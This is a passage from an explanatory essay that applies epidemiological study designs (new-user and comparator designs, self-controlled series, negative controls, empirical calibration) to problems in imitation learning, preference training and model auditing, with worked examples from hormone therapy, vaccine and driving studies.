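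On the gambling task, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02 on average and ESPER scored the maximum of 1. On a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57, ESPER 0.81 and a strong conventional method for offline reinforcement learning 0.70. Training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million frames of the puzzle data instead of 5% of them made no difference to its performance. Paster and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed because most of the standard test tasks involve little or no chance. They expect it to matter in driving and conversation, where chance plays a part.

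ESPER corrects for luck but not for hidden confounding. In the sports example, averaging over every logged shot would still mislead the coach, because no injured player took a shot. Likewise, putting the failures back into a demonstration set removes the selection on success but doesn't reveal why the operators chose as they did.

Three searches of the main preprint server for machine learning, pairing target trial emulation with imitation learning, reinforcement learning and preference data, found no work that emulated a target trial to train or audit a cloned policy. The searches didn't cover medical journals, so such a study may exist. Hospital policies learned through reinforcement learning, such as one for starting vasopressin in septic shock, are a separate case because they aren't clones. Researchers in that area have begun to study timing errors. *What a Data Release Must Preserve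 for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues on temporal misalignment in sepsis treatment and Frost and colleagues on the risks of resampling clinical records in time.

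## Comparator and new-user designs

The heart failure study that made digoxin look deadly compared people who started the drug with people who got usual care. People who take a drug have seen a doctor, have a condition the doctor thought worth treating, and agreed to take something for it, but none of this may be true of people who don't take the drug. Adjustment removes only the differences that appear in the records. Researchers can also make the comparison fairer from the start by using an active comparator, which is another treatment for the same condition.

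### Two drugs for one condition

In the earlier invented example, doctors gave a useless drug to 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones, and heart attacks occurred in 17% of treated patients and 8% of untreated ones. Now suppose doctors split the treated patients between two useless drugs, A and B, giving A to 60% of the frail ones and 40% of the robust ones. Heart attacks then occur in 17.9% of A's users and 15.9% of B's. The false difference shrinks from nine points to two, even though nobody has measured frailty.

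Comparing users of two drugs works only if doctors see the drugs as nearly interchangeable. Often they don't, because one drug is the next step up when the other stops working. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) describes a British study of chronic lung disease that compared 1,045 patients on an inhaled steroid plus a long-acting bronchodilator with 3,620 patients on other bronchodilators. The combination appeared to cut deaths by 52%.

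The researchers had first identified everyone who ever received the combination, then formed the comparison group from the remaining patients. Many of the combination's users had earlier taken the simpler drugs and survived long enough to switch, but the study didn't count that time toward the simpler drugs. In another group of patients, correcting this error moved the hazard ratio from 0.66 to 0.94. The randomized TORCH trial later found hazard ratios against placebo of 0.82 for the combination and 1.06 for the steroid alone. Researchers who use an active comparator therefore still need to set time zero correctly.

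### People already on a drug

Databases contain many people who have taken a drug for years, whom epidemiologists call prevalent users. They are a selected group because people whom the drug killed or made ill early on are no longer among them.

Imagine 1,000 women who start a drug and 1,000 who don't. In each group, 200 women are vulnerable to heart attacks and the others never have one. A vulnerable woman has a 10% risk each year without the drug. The drug raises this to 50% in the first year and has no effect after that. Women leave the study after a heart attack.

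| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in year one | 100 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Vulnerable women remaining | 100 of 900 | 180 of 980 |
| Heart attacks in year two | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 18 of 980 (1.8%) |

A drug that helps nobody causes 80 heart attacks before a study of it begins in year two. The study finds a 40% lower risk among users because many of the most susceptible users have already had heart attacks and are no longer in the comparison. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles.

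A new-user design avoids the problem by following people from the start of treatment. Hansford and colleagues explain that researchers usually set a look-back period and include only people who didn't use the drug during it. The design also matches the decision a doctor and patient face about whether to start treatment.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known case is hormone therapy. Women take estrogen, often with a progestin, for hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. In the 1980s and 1990s, observational studies found that users had less heart disease than nonusers. Suissa cites a 1998 analysis that pooled these studies and estimated a relative risk of 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for estrogen with a progestin.

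Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, followed 70,533 American nurses for up to 20 years. After adjustment for age alone, current users had a relative risk of 0.54 for major coronary events, compared with women who had never used hormones. Adjusting for other risk factors raised it to 0.61, largely because users were leaner and smoked less. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that little confounding was left.

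The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Its monitoring board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. In *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) reported a final hazard ratio of 1.24 for the disease, with 39 cases per 10,000 women per year on hormones and 33 on placebo. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports a ratio of 0.95 from a companion trial of estrogen alone, compared with the earlier figure of 0.55 for the nurses.

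The extra risk was concentrated in the first year, when the ratio was 1.81. The ratio was between 1.25 and 1.45 in years two to five, and 0.70 from year six on. Manson and colleagues warn against taking the 0.70 as a late benefit. Hormones may have brought forward heart attacks in susceptible women, leaving fewer such women in the hormone group later. Looking only at the trial's final years would mean comparing prevalent users with non-users, even though the trial was randomized.

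The nurses' study could easily miss harm that occurred soon after a woman started hormones. It recorded hormone use by questionnaire every two years and classified each woman by her latest answer, so a nurse who began hormones a month after answering and had a heart attack six months later counted as a non-user. Adjusting for a measure such as cholesterol could also remove some of the drug's own effect, because a long-term user's cholesterol is partly a result of the treatment. In the trial, hormones lowered LDL cholesterol by about 13% relative to placebo within a year.

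In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials. Each trial compared eligible women who started the combined hormones with eligible women who didn't.

| Comparison (combined hormones) | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses: current users against never-users | 0.64 | 0.49–0.85 |
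| Trial: whole follow-up | 1.24 | 1.00–1.54 |
| Trial: first year | 1.81 | 1.09–3.01 |
| Nurses: starters against non-starters, first two years | 1.42 | 0.92–2.20 |
| Nurses: starters against non-starters, whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78–1.18 |

The new design changed the estimate from a 36% reduction in risk to roughly no effect, using data from the same group of nurses. The evidence for early harm is weaker, since the confidence interval for the first two years includes no effect. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's result when they did the analysis.

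Researchers still explain the original discrepancy in different ways. Hansford and colleagues attribute it to prevalent users. Suissa blames immortal time in several other hormone studies, including one of women after heart bypass surgery in which 50 of the 92 "users" started hormones only during follow-up. Hernán and colleagues think most of the gap between the nurses' results and the trial's comes from differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause. They estimated a ratio of 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. The trial's figures were 0.89 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.71 for those at least twenty years past it, though that trend could have been due to chance.

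These explanations overlap, because length of follow-up matters so much only if the harm comes early, and studies of prevalent users miss early harm. But if the effect depends on time since menopause, even two perfect studies could disagree when they enroll women of different ages. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers papers from 2000 to 2019, and its observational studies still show 21% fewer heart attacks among users. The women in its trials were older and had more underlying disease than those in its observational studies.

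### Comparing people with themselves

Hormone users differed from other women in weight and smoking, and probably in ways that no questionnaire recorded. A self-controlled design removes such differences by comparing each person with themselves at another time. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* (Rudan, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2024) describes using this kind of design to study the safety of Covid-19 vaccines. In its basic form, a self-controlled case series includes only people who had the outcome. It compares how often the outcome occurred in a risk period just after the exposure with how often it occurred in a baseline period.

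Suppose that person i has events at a rate of exp(αᵢ) per day at baseline and exp(αᵢ + β) per day in the risk period. The risk period lasts r days and the baseline period b days. If the person had exactly one event, then

P(event fell in the risk period) = r·exp(β) / ( r·exp(β) + b )

The term αᵢ no longer appears. It represented every fixed characteristic of the person, recorded or not, such as genes, sex or a long-standing illness. If 12 of 20 events fell in a 30-day risk period and 8 in a 60-day baseline, the daily rate was three times as high in the risk period.

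Comparing people with themselves doesn't cancel out factors that change over time. If a vaccination campaign coincides with a flu outbreak, flu cases will cluster after the vaccine. Hospitals may also admit people more readily in some months than in others. An event can also affect the exposure, since people usually have to be well to get a vaccine. They therefore look unusually healthy in the two weeks beforehand, and using those weeks as the baseline would make the vaccine look harmful. A Scottish study of 12- to 17-year-olds instead used days 75 to 15 before the first dose. It found no significant increase in hospital stays, though the numbers were small. Other studies using this design detected anaphylaxis, a known reaction, in the week after the first dose.

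The effect also has to wear off, and the outcome shouldn't often be fatal, because patients who die have no later period to compare. Hormone therapy would be a poor candidate for this design because women take it for years, their risk of heart attack rises with age, and some heart attacks are fatal.

### Frames that continue an action

Most frames in a driving log show the driver continuing an action that began earlier. Suppose a log contains 100 stops of 50 frames each, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last frame of each stop. Only 100 of the 5,000 frames show the driver starting to move, so a policy that never moves would match the driver in 98% of these frames.

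Codevilla, López and colleagues called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their policies took one camera image and the car's current speed as input. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stayed stationary, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble moving again. Copycat policies get the same result by inferring the previous action from several frames, but these policies needed only the current speed.

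Codevilla and colleagues found that adding driving data can even lower performance, because ordinary driving accumulates faster than unusual situations do. Their remedy was to train the image network to predict the car's speed as well as the controls. This pushes the network to learn visual cues related to speed, such as traffic lights and free space ahead, and to rely less on the speed reading. Even so, *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still describes models that stop and stay stopped whenever their speed is close to zero.

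The new-user design suggests concentrating on the moments when an action begins, which a developer can do by giving those frames more weight in training. The other frames still have to stay in the data, because a clone trained only on the 100 starts would learn to accelerate at red lights. It needs the frames in which the driver could have moved off but waited, just as Hernán and colleagues needed the women who could have started hormones but didn't.

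The reason for doing so is also different. Long-term users of a drug are a misleading sample because some of the people it harmed are no longer among them. Frames from the middle of a stop are sound records, but they are numerous and contain little information about why drivers move off.

### Giving more weight to changes

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed a method of this kind in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They present it as a remedy for unbalanced data and don't draw on epidemiology. They argue that training favors a copycat whenever a good driving policy would make more errors on the log than the log has changes of action. In the invented log, a policy that responds to the road but gets 3% of frames wrong has a higher error than the policy that never moves, which gets 2% wrong.

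Their method begins by training a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. This network does well while the expert carries on as before and badly when the expert reacts to something new. Its squared error on frame t, written eₜ, therefore marks the frames that matter. The policy then trains on a weighted loss

L(π) = Σ f(eₜ) × ( π(oₜ) − aₜ )²

where oₜ is the recent images, aₜ is the expert's action, and f gives more weight to frames with a larger eₜ. In the simplest version, frames above some cutoff get a fixed extra weight and all others count once. If each start in the invented log counts ten times, the error of the policy that never moves rises from 2% to 17%, while a policy whose errors are spread evenly stays at 3%.

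Wen and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with dense traffic. The table shows the share of test drives the car completed, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One image, plain cloning | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several images, plain cloning | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several images, extra weight on changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Several images, 120,000 expert queries (DAgger) | 35.2% | 28.3% |
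| Several images, extra weight on rare actions | 20.3% | 14.7% |

All of these policies used Codevilla and colleagues' speed prediction, so the weighting helped beyond what that provided. But when the policies were given their current speed, the weighted policy only matched one that sees a single image. The weighting removed the harm done by the extra images but gained little from them. The gain is clearer when speed is withheld, because the policy then needs several images to tell how fast it is going.

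Weighting by how rare an action is did worse than no weighting. Braking is common in traffic, so this scheme presumably misses the moment when a driver begins to brake. When speed was given, the successful policy had a slightly higher overall error on held-out expert data, because it did better on the few changes but a little worse on everything else.

When Wen and colleagues made the weights too steep, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane. They also warn that mistakes in the recorded actions would get large weights, since past actions don't predict mistakes either. The method would probably also emphasize frames where a driver moves off because a passenger says so, even though that cause is missing from the log. The demonstrator in these tests was a program with access to the simulator's internal state, so the tests don't show how the method copes with human drivers. In *Resolving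 Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) later changed the network's architecture instead and reported better results than existing methods.

### Two answers to one prompt

Preference data come with a comparator built in. Both responses answer the same prompt, and the same person judges them at nearly the same time, so the comparison is also self-controlled. To see what this cancels, suppose that user i scores response y to prompt x as

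s(i, x, y) = a(x) + b(i) + q(x, y) + h(i, y)

Here a is how much people like any answer to this prompt, b is how generous the user is, q is what the response itself contributes, and h is this user's particular taste for this kind of response. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that y beats y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

s(i, x, y) − s(i, x, y′) = q(x, y) − q(x, y′) + h(i, y) − h(i, y′)

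Both a and b have dropped out, just as αᵢ did for the vaccines. They would remain in thumbs-up ratings of single answers, so if cheerful users happened to get longer answers, users would appear to prefer longer answers.

Pairing does not remove the taste term, which is the interaction between user and response. In the earlier medical chatbot example, clinicians chose the technical answer 90% of the time and laypeople chose it 20% of the time. The technical answer's Bradley–Terry score is therefore 2.2 points higher than the other answer's among clinicians and 1.4 points lower among laypeople.

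Every difference between the two responses also remains in the comparison, including differences that should not count. The simplest way to deal with a nuisance feature such as length is to match on it, keeping only pairs whose responses are about equally long. Meta used a rough version of this for its chatbot characters, with a filter that limited differences in length and emoji count.

### Training on ties

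Instead of matching, the developer can balance the data by adding pairs that differ only in the nuisance feature and letting each side win half the time. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues call such pairs ties and examine which ones are worth including. They mention two earlier methods, by Liu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, that construct similar pairs and train on large numbers of them.

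Direct preference optimization trains a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores each response by a constant times the log of how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it. One analysis of this method assumes that the score is a weighted sum of core features, which people care about, and spurious ones. Training can then put weight on a spurious feature because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it is correlated with a core feature and picks up some of that feature's predictive power. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

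For a tie on which the model's two scores differ by m, the average loss is

L(m) = −½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

This loss is lowest when m = 0, so training pulls the two scores together. The pull is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is nearly at its maximum when m is 4. It is zero when the model has no preference, so those ties add nothing to training. Some ties make the model rely more on spurious features, because training readjusts its other weights at the same time.

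Moya and colleagues derive a formula for each tie's effect, but it requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. Their more practical rule is to train once without ties, score the candidates, and keep those with the largest gap between the two scores. Under some assumptions about how the ties are distributed, no other rule that uses only these gaps does better on average.

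They tested the rule on a small Llama model. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, were only correlated with good hotels in the training data. In the other task, the safe answer was always preferred and usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed both correlations. Training on 500 ties picked at random gave an accuracy of 74.6% for hotels and 59.3% for emojis. Picking the 500 ties by the rule raised accuracy to 92.1% and 68.4%. For hotels, training on 300 ties picked by the rule worked better than training on 750 random ones.

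The researchers had planted the spurious features themselves, so they could make perfect ties by swapping hotel details or deleting emojis. Length is harder to isolate, because cutting 100 words from an answer may also remove a warning, and a tie made that way would teach the model that warnings are worthless. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties for ordinary preference data. A tie also reflects the developer's view that a feature shouldn't count, so if users really do like emojis, training on ties teaches the model to disregard that preference.

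### What the comparisons cost

Each of these designs answers a narrower question than the one people usually start with. Comparing drug A with drug B doesn't show whether either is better than nothing, and if both cause bleeding equally often, the comparison won't reveal the bleeding risk. Votes between two responses have the same limitation. If both flatter the user equally, the vote contains no information about flattery.

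New-user designs also discard most of the data. In Grodstein and colleagues' study, women in their first recorded year of hormone use accounted for only 8% of current users' follow-up time and 9 of their 259 coronary events. This is partly why the reanalysis has such wide intervals. Hansford and colleagues note that researchers are developing designs that keep prevalent users and account for the depletion, but these can be hard to apply and interpret.

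The groups left to compare may have little overlap. Comparing two drugs requires doctors who prescribe both to similar patients, and there are few such patients when guidelines reserve one drug for severe cases. Similarly, when responses are matched on length, the remaining pairs may come mostly from simple factual questions, where every answer is short. A reward model trained on those pairs would have few examples of questions that need a long answer, so it could learn little about when extra length is worthwhile.

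## Negative controls as tests for hidden bias

Weighting, matching and comparator designs all reduce confounding, but none of them shows how much is left. To find out, researchers can run the same analysis on a question whose answer they already know. Suppose a drug cannot cause hip fractures, but a study finds that its users have more hip fractures than other people. Something other than the drug must explain the difference, and it may also distort the study's main result. Epidemiologists call the hip fractures a negative control, a term they took from laboratory research.

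### Outcomes and exposures that should show no effect

Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, define two kinds. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure does not affect but that shares the biases of the outcome under study. A negative control exposure does not affect the outcome but shares the biases of the exposure under study. Let A be the exposure, Y the outcome and U a hidden cause of both, and let N stand for the control. The diagrams are then:

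- Main study: A ← U → Y, and perhaps also A → Y
- Negative control outcome: A ← U → N, with no arrow from A to N
- Negative control exposure: N ← U → Y, with no arrow from N to Y

The arrow from U to the control matters as much as the missing arrow from the drug to the control. In the earlier invented example, doctors gave a useless drug to 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones, which made it appear to cause heart attacks. Suppose that 10% of frail patients and 2% of robust ones break a hip. Fractures then occur in 8.4% of treated patients and 3.6% of untreated ones, and this difference reveals the confounding. Suppose instead that 1% of patients get appendicitis, whether frail or not. Appendicitis is equally common in the treated and untreated groups, so a researcher who used it as the control would miss the confounding, although the heart attack result is just as misleading.

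Trang and colleagues use antibiotics to illustrate a control exposure. Researchers want to know whether fluoroquinolones cause seizures, but doctors prescribe them for respiratory infections, which can themselves raise the risk of seizures. Doctors also treat these infections with macrolides, which studies have not shown to cause seizures. If seizures are more common after macrolides too, the infection probably explains at least part of the apparent effect of fluoroquinolones. Otherwise, the infection is a less likely explanation, unless doctors save fluoroquinolones for the worst infections.

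A control exposure can also suggest bias where there is none. Suppose some hidden factor leads people to take both antibiotics but has no effect on seizures. People who take macrolides will then also take more fluoroquinolones. If fluoroquinolones cause seizures, macrolides will appear to cause them too, even though nothing confounds the main result. Trang and colleagues suggest running the analysis with and without adjustment for the main drug, and treating any difference between the results as a warning.

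A negative control that suits one study design may be useless in another. One self-controlled study of Covid-19 vaccines used hip fractures to check whether changes in hospital use during the pandemic had distorted its results. In a study comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same dates, both groups would have been at the same stage of the pandemic, so hip fractures couldn't have revealed this problem.

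### Summer infections in a study of flu vaccines

Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Spotlight influenza*, compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people aged 65 to 100 in Finland over eight flu seasons, with about a million people per season. Healthy-user bias was one concern, but vaccinated people might also be sicker than others, because chronic illness is a good reason to get the vaccine. The researchers used hospital visits for acute respiratory infections between July and September as a control outcome. Hardly any flu circulates in Finland in those months, so the vaccine can't prevent many of these visits, but frail people still make more of them.

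Before adjustment, vaccinated people had more summer visits in all seven years, with hazard ratios from 1.08 to 1.40. They were evidently frailer, which would make the vaccine look less effective than it is. Adjusting for age, sex, previous vaccination, nights in hospital over the past five years, and chronic conditions brought the ratios down to between 1.00 and 1.08. In two of the seven summers the confidence interval still excluded 1, but Baum and colleagues judged the remaining confounding negligible. They also tried 655 other ways of adjusting, and only 18 did slightly better.

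The control also gives a rough idea of how much the remaining bias matters. For the winter of 2012–13, the adjusted hazard ratio for flu was 0.69, or 31% effectiveness. The following summer had the largest remaining bias, a ratio of 1.08. If the same bias affected the winter estimate, the corrected ratio would be 0.69 / 1.08 = 0.64, or 36% effectiveness. This estimate is well within the original confidence interval of 15–44%.

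Baum and colleagues note one weakness of a summer control. Some of the frailest people die during the winter, so the two groups may be more alike by July than they were when the flu was circulating.

### Empirical calibration

A single control gives only one estimate of the bias, and the bias in the main result could be larger or smaller. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, used dozens of controls. They repeated three published analyses as closely as they could. A cohort study tested whether isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, injures the liver. A self-controlled case series and a case–control study tested whether sertraline, an antidepressant, causes bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. The case–control study compared the earlier drug use of people who had a bleed with that of people who did not.

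Their method, empirical calibration, has four steps.

1. Find many drugs that do not cause the outcome. The team searched drug labels, a reference book and the literature, and had enough data on 34 such drugs for liver injury and 46 for bleeding.
2. Estimate the effect of each one with the same study design. Write yᵢ for the logarithm of the estimated ratio for drug i, and τᵢ for its standard error. The true value is zero, so any yᵢ too large to be chance is bias.
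3. Fit a bell curve to the biases. The method assumes that they follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and finds the values of μ and σ that make the observed estimates most probable.
4. Compare the drug of interest with that curve instead of with zero.

An ordinary significance test divides the estimate by its standard error, z = y / τ. The calibrated version is

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

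An ordinary test should find a significant effect for about 5% of drugs that have none. It found one for 17 of the 34 control drugs (50%) in the cohort study and for 33 of 46 (72%) in each of the two bleeding studies. After calibration, the counts fell to 2 of 34 in the cohort study and to 5 of 46 and 3 of 46 in the bleeding studies.

In the case–control study, μ was 0.90 and σ was 0.35. Since e^0.90 is about 2.5, a typical drug with no effect on bleeding appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by 2.5. Sertraline's estimate was slightly lower, at 2.2, and accounting for this bias raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71. In the cohort study, the average bias was close to zero and isoniazid's estimate was 4.0, so its result remained significant at p = 0.01.

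The same numbers can be used to widen a confidence interval:

calibrated interval = y − μ ± 1.96 × √(σ² + τ²)

For sertraline in the case–control study, this changes the interval from 1.9–2.5 to roughly 0.4–1.8. A bigger database would shrink τ but not σ, so beyond some point more patients would hardly narrow the interval. Sertraline may still cause bleeding, since an 80% increase in the odds is within the new interval. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that calibration will probably cause researchers to miss many more real effects, and they would prefer study designs that don't need it.

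The formula for the interval assumes that the bias is the same whatever the drug's true effect. To check this, researchers need positive controls, which are outcomes on which the drug has a known effect. These are hard to find, so in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (2018) Schuemie's group made artificial ones by modifying negative controls. The calibrated intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, as they should.

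Calibration works less well when its assumptions fail. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) stresses that the biases must follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance researchers can estimate correctly. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) tested the method on simulated patients with known treatment effects. Under most kinds of bias, especially hidden confounding, calibrated intervals contained the true effect more often than uncalibrated ones. But calibration did not consistently bring the estimate closer to the true effect, and the results depended heavily on whether the controls shared the main outcome's confounders.

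### Methylphenidate and heart disease

Methylphenidate is a stimulant for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that raises heart rate and blood pressure. *Methylphenidate and Long-Term Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases* (Berthod, Loppinet and colleagues, 2026) used French national health data to compare 212,216 people who started the drug with 636,648 non-users of the same age and sex. Over about four years, 9.2 in 1,000 users and 3.0 in 1,000 non-users developed cardiovascular disease. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 2.37 (confidence interval 2.21–2.54).

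The researchers then ran the same analysis on 26 outcomes that they did not expect the drug to affect, such as appendicitis, scoliosis and pneumonia. Users had a significantly higher risk of 13 of these outcomes and a significantly lower risk of none. Calibration reduced the hazard ratio for cardiovascular disease to 1.85 and widened its interval to 1.55–2.21, roughly twice the original width.

Berthod and colleagues suspect that users see doctors more often, so doctors diagnose more of their conditions. Calibration can allow for this bias because it also affects the control outcomes, at least in part, but calibration can't allow for a bias that affects only cardiovascular outcomes. If ADHD itself raises cardiovascular risk, for example, the comparison with non-users is confounded, and a control outcome such as scoliosis will not reveal it.

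High blood pressure, the most common cardiovascular diagnosis in the study, raises a similar problem because guidelines recommend regular blood pressure checks for people on methylphenidate. Doctors will therefore find high blood pressure in users that they would have missed in non-users, and these checks would not detect any of the 26 control conditions. The calibrated 1.85 is a better estimate than 2.37, but it could still be too high.

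### Controls that reassure falsely

A control can also miss a bias completely. Schuemie and colleagues give the example of a diet study that uses the last digit of people's zip codes as a control exposure. The digit has no effect on health, but it also shares no causes with diet, so the control will show no sign of bias however confounded the study is. Other foods would make much better controls.

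Plausible medical controls can have the same weakness. In *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, Chiang, Chiang and Koo (2026) compared ways of identifying breast cancer patients in a large database. One definition required a single diagnosis code, and a stricter one also required evidence of treatment. After matching on 13 characteristics, patients who met the stricter definition had a 26–32% higher death rate, but the groups generally differed little in either control outcome, appendicitis or hip fracture.

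Chiang and colleagues attribute the higher death rate to the kinds of patients each definition selects. The stricter definition may select people with more severe disease, and it excludes some who never had cancer. Appendicitis doesn't depend on how advanced a tumor is, so using it as a negative control was unlikely to reveal this difference. A researcher who treated meeting the stricter definition as a stand-in for receiving treatment, and who trusted the controls, could have concluded that cancer treatment increases the risk of death.

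### Bias in the log and reliance in the model

Negative controls can test whether a log of human behavior is biased, meaning that some feature is correlated with the human's choice without having caused it. They can also test whether a model trained on the log relies on that feature. A log can be biased without the model relying on the bias. For example, De Haan and colleagues' driving log contained the brake light, but a policy trained with the dashboard masked out couldn't use it.

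In the invented clinic described earlier, the bedside alert is a negative control for the log. The doctor never looked at the alert, so it could not have affected the treatment, yet it predicted the treatment well. This association shows that the doctor knew something missing from the log, in this case who was ill.

Real hospital logs may contain similar controls. If a nurse draws blood before the doctor writes a prescription but the laboratory reports the result afterwards, the doctor can't have seen the result. A developer could check whether the result still predicts the prescription after adjusting for everything in the policy's input. If it does, the doctor probably had information that the policy lacks. This check would help the developer decide whether more data of the same kind could fix a failing clone, without running the clone on patients. Statisticians can sometimes also use such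 controls to correct an estimate, but this requires stronger assumptions.

The developer can find out what the model relies on by changing its input and checking whether its output changes. This is an experiment rather than an observational study, because the developer sets the input and keeps everything else the same. If switching on the alert changes the clone's decision from "don't treat" to "treat", no confounder can explain the difference. Drug researchers can't do this because they can't replay a patient's history with only the treatment changed.

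The experiment shows only which changes affect the model's behavior. To call the model's reaction a mistake, the developer also has to know that the change would not have affected what the human did.

### Removing irrelevant road users

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment on models that predict a car's path over the next few seconds. They used recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Five people watched each scene and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that might have influenced the driver. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of road users were relevant.

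The researchers then deleted irrelevant road users from the recordings and reran the models. Each model predicts six paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error in a typical scene by 0.07 to 0.23 meters, depending on the model, or 25–38% of the original error.

Most of this did not show up in the average error. For one model, MultiPath++, that error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 meters, because predictions got better in some scenes and worse in others. A developer who runs such a test should therefore measure the change in each output before averaging.

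Roelofs and colleagues also compared different deletions. The table gives the average size of the change in error across all their models.

| Road users deleted | Change in error |
|---|---|
| All the relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All the irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| An equal number of irrelevant ones as relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| All the stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting relevant road users had almost three times the effect of deleting the same number of irrelevant ones, so the models do distinguish between them. Deleting all the irrelevant ones had a much larger effect partly because there are so many more of them. Removing them all also leaves a nearly empty street, which may be rare in the training data. Some of the change could therefore come from the unusual scene rather than from reliance on any particular parked car.

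There are other possible explanations. In some scenes the models predicted paths that broke the rules of the road after other cars were removed, which suggests that they had been inferring the road's position from those cars, even though they also had a map. Models that had overfitted their training data were also more sensitive to the removals. The labels could also be wrong in places. In a line of five cars, the labelers had to mark only the one directly in front, but a driver may well react to brake lights further ahead.

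Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one model's sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.183 meters and its ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819. Deleting road users whether or not they were moving reduced sensitivity less and increased the ordinary error. Training on more data also made the models less sensitive.

### Predicting an outcome that the model should not

A developer can also test a model with something like a negative control outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for algorithms that inform decisions such as university admissions. A law school wants to know who will succeed, but success is hard to measure, so it uses stand-ins such as grades. The test checks whether a model's score predicts these stand-ins better than it predicts something it should not predict, such as race.

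The test first uses held-out data to convert the score into a probability, separately for each outcome. For each applicant, it then ranks the outcomes by how badly the model predicted them. The model passes if the forbidden outcome is among the worst predicted more often than expected by chance.

Coston applied this test to a simple model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of applicants and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of applicants, so the model failed for race. A version trained to hide race from a second network also failed.

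Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference. Here there is another reason for caution, which is that white applicants made up 93% of the data. A model with no information about race could give everyone a 93% probability of being white and have an average log loss of about 0.25. A model with no information about grades would have a loss of about 0.69, since half the students are above the median. Race can therefore look well predicted even when the score contains no information about it, and converting the scores to probabilities doesn't correct this.

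Another of Coston's measures, the AUC, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how large the groups are. It is the chance that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The simple model's AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict, which is good reason to worry about the model. The second version's failure is harder to interpret, because its scores were less correlated with race than with any of the permitted outcomes.

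The AUC of 0.89 shows that test scores and college grades, combined in this way, indicate race better than they indicate success. Even an AUC that high doesn't show that the model relies on race, which was not one of its inputs. Coston found something similar in COMPAS, a score that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. Its AUC was 0.70 for being arrested again and 0.69 for being under 25.

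The same idea could help detect copycat policies, with the expert's previous action as the forbidden outcome. In the earlier example of 100 frames at a traffic light, a policy that repeats the driver's last action matches the driver's current action in 99 frames and the previous action in all 100. A policy that responds to the light would match the current action in all 100 frames and the previous action in 99.

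### Hiding the part of the input that should matter

A third test is to train a second model on inputs that lack the part that should matter, and measure how much accuracy remains. Machine learning researchers call this a partial-input baseline. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures should do badly if it is given only the questions. If it does well, the dataset lets a model guess the answers without the pictures.

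Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, used this approach on models that predict the results of clinical trials. The benchmark contains 9,996 comparisons between a treatment group and a comparison group, from 7,207 registered trials. Each model makes its predictions twice, once with a full description of the trial and once without the names and descriptions of the treatments. Koyun defines

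interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the treatment shown) / (squared error with the treatment hidden)

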